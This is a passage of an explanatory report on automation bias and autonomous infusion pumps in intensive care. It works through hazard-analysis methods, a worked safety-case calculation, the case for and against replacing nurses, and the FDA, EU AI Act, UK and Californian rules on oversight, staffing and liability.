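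People in every group thought AI could reduce mistakes, but they were less sure it would save time. One nurse said that adjusting a pump was part of assessing the patient, so automating the adjustment would "only free up seconds". This is one person's estimate, but a hospital could easily test it by timing nurses at work. If the nurse is right, a hospital that cuts nursing hours because pumps adjust themselves would mostly cut the time nurses spend assessing patients.

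### Three ways to look for hazards

The SAM team used three methods to look for hazards. The University of York's *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour* gives an example of what each tends to reveal.

| Method | How it works | Example of a finding | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) | Studies how everyday work varies and why | Written prescriptions are rarely complete, often for good practical reasons | Rare events with severe consequences |
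| SHERPA (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) | Breaks a task into steps and asks how people could get each one wrong | A nurse puts a correctly printed label on the wrong syringe | Technical faults, such as a network failure |
| Bow-tie analysis, using software called SMART | Maps the barriers that should prevent a hazard or limit its harm | The pump goes beyond clinical guidelines although nobody has authorised it to | Everyday trade-offs and the psychology of mistakes |

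All three findings matter for an autonomous pump. If it won't start without a complete electronic prescription, an urgent patient may have to wait, or staff may find a way around the rule. In Derby, nurses sometimes gave a drug first and obtained the prescription afterwards. If the label is on the wrong syringe, the barcode check will still approve the syringe. A pump that exceeds its authority could give an unsuitable dose even if the nurse has set it up correctly.

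The examples show what each method is designed to look for, but they are not a fair comparison of the methods. The University of York points out that a fair comparison is impossible, because an analyst who applies one method learns about the system before applying the next. The examples still show why a manufacturer that used only one method would struggle to satisfy the FDA's request for an argument that the hazard analysis is complete.

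*Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 safety projects, including SAM and AI Clinician, and concluded that only one had applied a method to understand the wider work system. That count seems too low, because the SAM team used FRAM, which is such a method. But the paper's broader criticism is fair, because many of the projects tested a technology without studying how it would change the jobs around it.

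### Skills, awareness and taking back control

The people interviewed for SAM wanted nurses to keep practising skills that the pump would take over, such as calculating doses and interpreting glucose results. They also wanted staff to learn what the AI could get wrong. Sujan and colleagues describe a simulator study that suggests which skills are most at risk. The 16 Boeing 747 pilots in the study, who were used to automation, could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. A nurse might likewise remember how to change a pump's rate but become slower to judge what the rate should be.

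Staff also need situation awareness, which means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. Interviewees thought continuous feedback and alerts would help. Alerts are a doubtful solution in a unit that already has too many, and the pump can only raise alerts about problems it detects. An interviewee involved in staff education asked what the pump would do if it reached its usual maximum rate and the patient's glucose still hadn't fallen. It could keep raising the insulin, or stop and call somebody. The right response depends on whether the patient is resistant to insulin or the infusion line has come loose.

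The SAM team says designers of a handover from machine to nurse must decide when it should happen, who should take over, what information that person needs and how to deliver it. They recommend warning the nurse before the pump reaches the limit of what it can control, and showing the pump's recent actions and a forecast. This would be much better than a sudden alarm, but it would not help if a faulty glucose sensor gave plausible readings, because nothing would trigger a handover.

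The SAM researchers also warn that the job could change from caring for a patient to supervising equipment. One developer compared the new role to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room. The team suggests that hospitals might need a new kind of specialist nurse to manage AI systems. The former patients were generally positive about the technology but still wanted a nurse's company. Sujan and colleagues warn that other tasks could fill any time saved and take nurses away from the bedside. A nurse who spends the shift watching screens would also lose the chance to notice that a patient is sweating, confused or in pain.

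### A worked fragment of a safety case

A simple calculation shows how much a safety case can depend on the human check. Suppose that software recommends a new dose every hour for each of 20 patients, and that one recommendation in 1,000 is unsafe:

recommendations per day = 20 × 24 = 480

unsafe recommendations per day = 480 ÷ 1,000 = 0.48

unsafe doses reaching a patient per day = 0.48 × (1 − share that staff stop)

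In the simulated bedside experiment at Imperial, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe doses, or 92% if requests for a second opinion count as stops. At those rates, an unsafe dose would reach a patient about once every 12 to 26 days. The lower rates in the table are invented to show what could happen if each nurse covered more patients and had less time to check doses.

| Share of unsafe doses stopped | Time between unsafe doses reaching a patient | Number per year |
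|---|---|---|
| 92% | 26 days | 14 |
| 83% | 12 days | 30 |
| 60% (assumed) | 5 days | 70 |
| 30% (assumed) | 3 days | 123 |
| 0% (nobody checks) | 2 days | 175 |

Nobody has measured how quickly the share falls as nurses take on more patients, but they certainly have less time for each one. Doctors in the eye-tracking part of the Imperial experiment took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient. A nurse who took that long over each hourly recommendation would spend about 5 minutes an hour checking doses for one patient and 22 minutes for four. Nurses who already knew their patients would probably be faster, but they would also have other work to do.

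If the hospital removed the check, the software would need to be much safer to keep the same result. To match a check that stops 83% of unsafe recommendations, it could make at most one unsafe recommendation in about 5,900. To match one that stops 92%, it could make at most one in 12,500. By the rule of three, testers would need to see about 17,600 consecutive recommendations with none unsafe to support the first target, and 37,500 to support the second.

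A unit of this size would produce that many recommendations in 37 to 78 days, but the rule assumes that each one is a separate test, and hourly recommendations for one patient are not. They rely on the same sensor and the same diagnosis, so one misplaced sensor could produce a whole night of unsafe doses. The testers would therefore need many more patients than if each recommendation were a separate test, and clinicians would have to judge every recommendation without relying on the software's own data.

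Most of the other inputs are unknown too:

- **The rate of unsafe recommendations.** One in 1,000 is an assumption. If the software made unsafe recommendations as often as the retrained AI Clinician chose one of its four unsafe decisions, one would get past staff every 15 to 33 hours. The definitions of "unsafe" differ, so this is only a warning about how sensitive the result is.
- **The share that nurses would stop.** The Imperial figures come from doctors judging extreme doses, so they may be too high for nurses on a working unit.
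- **The effect of false alarms.** If staff also stopped 29% of safe doses, as the Imperial doctors did, this unit would have about 139 needless interruptions a day, or one every ten minutes.
- **The harm from each unsafe dose.** A nurse might correct one within a minute, while another might run for an hour.
- **The number of unsafe doses without the software.** Thirty a year could be a disaster or an improvement, depending on how many unsafe doses nurses and doctors choose now.

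The last of these matters most to a hospital deciding whether to replace staff, because it has to compare two imperfect systems.

### The case for replacing staff, and the replies

Supporters of automation can fairly say that safety cases tend to compare a machine with an ideal nurse, when many hospitals have too few nurses and those they have are tired. If a unit closes a bed for lack of staff, the patient who needed it may get no intensive care. A pump that managed routine adjustments might let the unit keep the bed open.

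A staff shortage changes the comparison, and a hospital should use its real staffing levels in its safety case. But an understaffed unit has fewer people to take over when automation fails. Suppose five nurses look after 20 patients on automated noradrenaline, four each, and a shared software fault stops every pump. If each takeover lasts five minutes, each nurse's fourth patient waits 15 minutes for a takeover to begin. In that time, the amount of drug in the blood could halve three to six times. Pumps that kept running at their last rate would be safer, so the staffing decision depends heavily on what the equipment does when it fails.

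Human error is another good reason to automate. Sujan and colleagues cite estimates of 237 million medication errors a year in England and more than 700 resulting deaths, and research suggesting that errors are five times as likely with intravenous drugs as with others. These estimates imply about one death for every 340,000 errors, so the number of errors alone makes the potential benefit look larger than it is. An autonomous pump would also prevent only some errors, such as miscalculations caused by tiredness. It could still deliver the contents of a mislabelled syringe.

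Machines are also more consistent than clinicians, and the closed-loop trials suggest that this can keep blood pressure steadier. But consistent software repeats the same mistake with every patient whose condition triggers it, whereas different nurses are less likely to all make that mistake at the same time. Some of the variation between clinicians is also useful, because a nurse may be right to depart from a protocol when a patient looks worse than expected from the monitor readings.

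The most difficult objection to keeping a human check is that the check may not work, because people are bad at watching reliable machines. In one driving study that Sujan and colleagues describe, people were trained on the limits of an automated car, yet within a week they spent most of their time reading or looking at their phones. The self-driving company Waymo has argued for removing human drivers completely because they cannot be relied on to react in time. A hospital could argue that a distracted supervisor offers false reassurance, and that it would be more honest to design the pump to work without one.

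Automation bias is a good reason not to give much credit to supervision in a safety case, but it doesn't follow that removing the supervisor is safe. In the worked example, a nurse who stopped only 30% of unsafe doses would prevent 52 a year. Nurses also do more besides supervising than the driver of a self-driving car does. They move the patient, clear blocked lines and notice bleeding, and any of these tasks can reveal a problem that the software has missed.

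Keeping a nurse mainly to take the blame would be no better. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, describe the risk of an operator becoming a "liability sink", held responsible for a machine's decisions. One of the SAM nurses imagined explaining to a coroner why a patient had not received noradrenaline: "Is it good enough to say well the pump didn't tell me?" Ryan and colleagues propose that a safety case should show who is responsible for each safety task, regardless of legal liability. For a nurse, the safety case should include evidence that they have the time, information and authority to do the task.

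The case for automating a task is much stronger than the case for replacing a person. A pump could adjust insulin within narrow limits while a nurse stayed with the patient, who would still get most of the benefit of faster, steadier dosing. To justify removing the nurse as well, a hospital would need evidence about everything else the nurse does.

### Claims that need new evidence

Once nobody checks each dose, several claims that used to rest partly on the nurse need evidence of their own.

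| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The software alone makes few enough unsafe decisions | Independent judgements of its doses in a large number of patients, including those whom earlier trials excluded |
| The system recognises when its information is wrong | Tests with misplaced sensors, blocked lines, wrong syringes and plausible false readings |
| Something else catches the problems that nurses notice by chance | Observation of what nurses find now, and a tested replacement for each kind of check |
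| A person can take over in time | Unannounced failures in a simulator, at night and with the planned number of staff, including several pumps failing together |
| Staff can still do the job by hand | Tests of their dosing decisions months after the pump has taken over |
| Patients do at least as well | Trials that compare the planned staffing with current staffing and measure injuries and deaths as well as time in target |

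A hospital could collect some of this evidence without putting patients at risk. It could have the software calculate doses but not give them, and ask clinicians to judge the doses later. This would help to estimate how often the software was wrong in real patients, including at night. It could not show what would have happened if the pump had given those doses, because the software would start each hour from a blood pressure that the nurse's dose had already corrected.

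## Regulation of decision support, autonomous devices and staffing

Regulators already ask manufacturers for some of this evidence. American and European rules on medical software both address automation bias, but they focus more on whether clinicians could check the machine than on whether they do. Staffing rules are separate, and those in California and the UK are based on numbers of nurses and doctors, regardless of what their equipment can do.

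### Four criteria for unregulated decision support

American law generally treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which covers software only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
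2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a single blood pressure reading or a practice guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The first two criteria depend partly on how often the software receives a measurement. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern. To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers list the software's inputs, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and show the user when a patient's data are missing or unusual.

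The exemption can cover alerts much like those in Lyell's prescribing experiment. The FDA's examples of exempt software include warnings about drug interactions and allergies, as long as the user can review the basis for them. Lyell's students could review the basis for their alerts, and most still followed false ones. The fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, and the FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to show that their software meets it.

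### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA issued the new guidance on 6 January 2026 without asking for public comment, and corrected it on 29 January. It replaced the FDA's 2022 guidance of the same name.

| Subject | 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Discussed under criterion 3 and applied to criterion 4 as well | Discussed under criterion 4 |
| Time-critical decisions | Software fails criteria 3 and 4 | Software fails criterion 4, and in the FDA's examples "3 or 4" |
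| A single recommendation | Software fails criterion 3 | Software still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| Risk scores | Software fails criterion 3 | No general rule, and the FDA will leave some longer-term scores alone |

Law firms disagree about how much this matters. Covington sees no fundamental move towards deregulation. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* argues that the FDA retreated from its concerns about automation bias and urgent decisions, and so let more software avoid regulation. On both points, the FDA's text supports Covington. The FDA moved the discussion of automation bias from one criterion to another, but software must still meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device.

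Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision already failed criterion 4, so Covington is slightly wrong to describe the FDA as adding urgent decisions to that criterion in 2026. National Law Review reported that the 6 January version still mentioned urgent decisions under criterion 3. The FDA's correction later that month deleted such a reference, with no practical effect on urgent software.

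The change for software that gives a single recommendation is more substantial. Such software still fails criterion 3, but the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules against it, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says, less accurately, that the software can now count as exempt. Developers can sell it without review for now, but the FDA can reverse that decision. The agency also doesn't explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

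In 2022 the FDA justified its stricter position by saying that people accept a single answer more readily than a list. The evidence for this claim is weak. In Spitzer's study, radiologists shown a ranked list of diagnoses usually chose the first one, even when it was wrong. The FDA's decision to drop the argument was therefore reasonable, but that doesn't mean single recommendations are safe.

The FDA kept its claim that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Cooley objects that the agency still cites only one paper, from 2004, to support it. Newer evidence is mixed. In Rosbach's study, pathology experts gave an AI's estimate more weight under time pressure but didn't abandon correct answers more often. A simpler justification for the rule is that a doctor with one minute to act can't carry out a five-minute review.

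### A sepsis dosing recommender under the FDA's criteria

Suppose software reads a patient's arterial pressure, blood results and current doses, then recommends one fluid rate and one noradrenaline dose for the next hour.

| Criterion | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No signals or patterns | Fails | An arterial line gives continuous readings, and the FDA treats even hourly heart rates and oxygen readings as a pattern |
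| 2. Medical information | Fails | In the FDA's examples, software that analyses a pattern fails this criterion too |
| 3. Support without direction | Fails | One dose is a specific treatment output |
| 4. Independent review | Fails | Dangerously low blood pressure needs a quick decision |

The new policy on single recommendations would not help the developer, because it applies only if the software meets the other criteria and no other option is appropriate. Doctors in the Imperial study chose different doses for the same patients, so the developer would struggle to argue that only one dose was appropriate.

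The developer could redesign the software so that a nurse typed in one pressure reading and received three possible doses with reasons. That might satisfy the first three criteria, but the software would still be a device because the decision would be just as urgent. The FDA also treats a sepsis alarm as a device, even if it uses only ordinary medical information.

By contrast, the FDA's examples of exempt software include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids. Both programs could appear on the same screen in intensive care. Unless the hospital labelled them, a nurse could not tell that the FDA had reviewed only one of them.

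### Closed-loop devices and IEC 60601-1-10

A machine that changes the dose itself is clearly a medical device. The FDA's non-binding guidance *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers systems that adjust insulin, anaesthetics or drugs such as noradrenaline. It refers makers of any infusion pump in the system to the FDA's pump guidance, which recommends a safety case.

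The FDA treats over-reliance as a hazard of the device. It advises manufacturers to consider automation bias, complacency, loss of skill and reduced awareness of the patient, because the user's role can change from acting to watching. It also wants manufacturers to compare the device with current practice. For example, if nurses currently base doses on a full assessment of the patient and the controller uses only blood pressure, the manufacturer should identify that difference.

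The most demanding recommendation in the FDA's guidance is that, when a device's instructions rely on a person to notice danger and step in, the manufacturer should provide test results showing that this is an adequate safeguard. The FDA acknowledges that a simulation may not be enough, because some errors appear only when people use the device in real conditions. It recommends that clinical studies record how users respond to faults, which the noradrenaline trials in Lyon and Paris could not do because no faults occurred.

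The tests may still be too small to show much. The FDA's general guidance on human factors testing suggests at least 15 people from each group of users. If 15 nurses all caught a planted fault, the true share of nurses who would miss it could be as high as 18%.

The FDA also recommends that trainees experience automation bias and equipment failures in practice sessions. The Berlin training experiments partly support this, but they suggest that the sessions would need to include both wrong advice from the automation and problems it misses.

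A controller may mask a patient's decline by raising the dose. The FDA guidance therefore recommends that the device display current and past doses, with an alarm if necessary. It also recommends warning the user when the device is near its limits, such as when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching the target.

A device switches to a fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. If a sensor is disconnected, for example, the pump might continue at a preset rate and alert the nurse. The FDA wants the screen to show why the mode changed, how much drug the patient has received and how their vital signs have changed. Designers should allow for the time a nurse needs to react, and the fallback mode should not stop the nurse from taking over.

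Choosing the preset rate is difficult. Suppose a patient needs 0.1 micrograms/kg/minute, but a misplaced sensor has led the controller to raise the dose to 0.2. If the sensor then disconnects and the pump holds its last rate, the patient keeps receiving twice the necessary dose. Returning to an earlier rate would be safer for this patient but could be dangerous for one whose infection had worsened.

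Much of the engineering detail comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, which the FDA recommends following unless the manufacturer has an equivalent method. The standard covers the controller's speed and accuracy of response, the effects of disturbances, data recording, alarms, fallback modes and usability. The FDA takes its definition of fallback from the standard but gives no such source for its definitions of automation bias and complacency. Meeting the standard may therefore not be enough to satisfy the FDA on over-reliance.

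### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union put automation bias into law. Article 14 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
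- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely

Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. In the prescribing experiment, students followed false alerts despite a warning. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective overall, so a regulator could reasonably ask for more than a warning in the manual. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not specify how many patients one person may oversee.

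An AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if European device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. That includes most software that informs treatment decisions. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the 2026 changes kept these devices in the high-risk group and that manufacturers must follow both the Act and device law.

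Some closed-loop systems may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The French noradrenaline controller, which uses fuzzy logic, might be an example. A nurse could become just as complacent about it as about a system that learned its rules from data, but only device law would apply to the controller.

Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet bind the makers of AI medical devices. A regulation of 8 July 2026 amended the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The high-risk rules will apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in the Act's separate list of uses, such as recruitment.

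The delay is partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Without the others, manufacturers lack an agreed way to show that oversight is effective.

Article 14 may never apply in full to medical devices. The amended Act, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets the European Commission limit several requirements, including Article 14, where product law protects people at least as well. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. European device law already requires manufacturers to reduce errors in use, but it does not mention automation bias, so the Commission would have to decide whether this general duty protects people as well as Article 14 does. The Commission cannot use this power to limit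 the hospital's duty under Article 26.

A separate reform of device law could go further. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of testing organisations, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform might take medical devices out of the AI Act. Its members test products, so they have a commercial interest in keeping the rules, but the possibility is real. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's December 2025 proposal. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) put Parliament's vote in December. The member states' governments must also agree before the reform is complete.

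### Duties of manufacturers and hospitals in England

In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of clinical software and DCB0160 to the health organisations that use it. Each party must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. Software that counts as a medical device must also comply with device law.

This division of responsibility suits automation bias, because the software and the conditions on the unit both contribute to it. The manufacturer of a dosing program knows how often it gave wrong advice in testing and whether the screen shows the age of a blood pressure reading. The hospital knows how many patients each nurse has and whether staff already ignore most alerts. If the hospital later gives each nurse more patients, its safety case may no longer describe the unit, even if the manufacturer's is still accurate.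 The staffing change therefore falls under DCB0160, but the hospital has to recognise it as a change to the safety of the software.

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, is also working on rules for AI. In 2024 it launched AI Airlock, a programme in which developers test AI devices with the regulator's help. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in health care.

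### Whether a device can count as staff

California requires at least one licensed nurse for every two intensive care patients at all times. Hospitals may not average this ratio over a shift, and a nurse counts only while giving direct patient care. The unit imagined earlier, with five nurses supervising 20 patients on automated noradrenaline, would be illegal there because 20 patients require at least ten nurses, even if every infusion adjusts itself.

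The UK's intensive care standards would also require at least ten nurses, and more if any of the patients were in the sickest group. These are professional standards, so a hospital that fell short would not automatically break the law. Unlike California's nurse ratios, they also cover doctors. A Californian hospital could meet its ratio while using software to reduce checks by doctors or pharmacists.

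Neither set of rules lets a hospital count a device as a nurse. California also bars hospitals from using unlicensed personnel instead of registered nurses for nursing functions, including giving medication. But that law covers people, and it doesn't clearly limit how much of a nurse's work a pump may do. A 2025 Oregon law bars the use of the title "nurse" for AI, which restricts what a company calls its product more than what the product does.

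Software can affect staffing indirectly. California's nurse-to-patient ratio is a minimum, and hospitals must add nurses when a scoring system shows that patients need more care. If the scores fell because pumps had taken over titration, a hospital might schedule fewer additional nurses. In a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 nurses by the union National Nurses United, half said their employer used software to score patients' needs. Of those, 69% said the scores did not match their own assessments. The union opposes many uses of AI, and its respondents may not be typical.

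### Proposals to replace staff

Documented attempts to substitute machines for clinicians have not extended to replacing intensive care staff. Hippocratic AI, an American company, attracted attention in 2024 by advertising AI agents for $9 an hour. These agents phone patients, for example to follow up after a hospital stay, and do not give bedside care. Sedasys was meant to be used without an anaesthetist, but only for routine procedures in healthy patients. The FDA's closed-loop guidance mentions reducing caregivers' workload so that they can focus on other care, but does not suggest employing fewer of them.

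Unions are nonetheless concerned that AI will replace nurses. National Nurses United has protested against hospitals' use of AI, and 60% of the nurses in its survey did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when introducing AI. The American Nurses Association accepts AI as a support for nurses but opposes using it in place of their knowledge and judgement. These positions are evidence of what nurses fear and want, but they don't establish that any hospital plans to remove its intensive care nurses.

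### Withdrawing review in stages

Outside intensive care, Utah is reducing doctors' checks in stages. In October 2026 it started a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

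Removing the check in stages is better than removing it all at once, because early mistakes can stop the expansion. But 100 patients is a small test. If the physician found no serious errors among them, the true rate could still be about 3%, and after 500 patients without one it could still be 0.6%. At a rate of 0.6%, a hypothetical weekly sample of 20 prescriptions would have only an 11% chance of including a serious error.

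Those limits also depend on the physician catching every error. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may approve it too readily, and that approval would then count as evidence of safety in the pilot. The test would be more independent if the physician chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, at least for some patients.

The stages suit acne treatment because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm and there is usually time to change it. Reviewing a noradrenaline dose after it was given would be too late for a patient whose blood pressure had collapsed. An intensive care unit could still give a system more authority in stages, starting by letting it calculate doses but not give them.

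### Who is liable

No general rule protects clinicians from liability for following software recommendations or for overriding them. In a negligence case, an American court usually asks what a reasonable clinician would have done in the circumstances. An English court asks whether a responsible body of clinicians would have supported the decision, and whether that view has a logical basis. A doctor who gives a plainly excessive dose because software recommended it can therefore be liable, and so can one who rejects good advice without a sound reason.

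Jurors may not treat the two mistakes alike. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. Each person read one of four scenarios, in which an AI recommended either standard or unusual care and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Accepting a recommendation for standard care reduced the doctor's risk of being held liable, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care and providing standard care instead gave no similar protection.

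The participants were members of the public reading short scenarios, and a real jury would hear from expert witnesses. But if the result holds in court, liability could encourage over-reliance. A doctor who is unsure about a recommendation would have a reason to accept it, because a record of overriding the computer may look bad later.

The hospital can share liability. It is usually responsible for its employees' negligence, and it may be at fault itself if it set the software up badly, did not train staff or left one nurse to supervise too many patients. Claims against the manufacturer depend on the country and the type of device. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review, so injured patients have more reason to sue the hospital or clinician. The European Union's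 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

Any of these claims could depend on what the machine displayed and when. The FDA recommends that closed-loop devices record mode changes, user inputs and how often clinicians intervened. Such a log could show that a nurse took over within a minute of an alarm, or that no alarm sounded. It would not show whether a nurse who left the dose unchanged had first compared the monitor with a cuff reading, unless the nurse had written that down.
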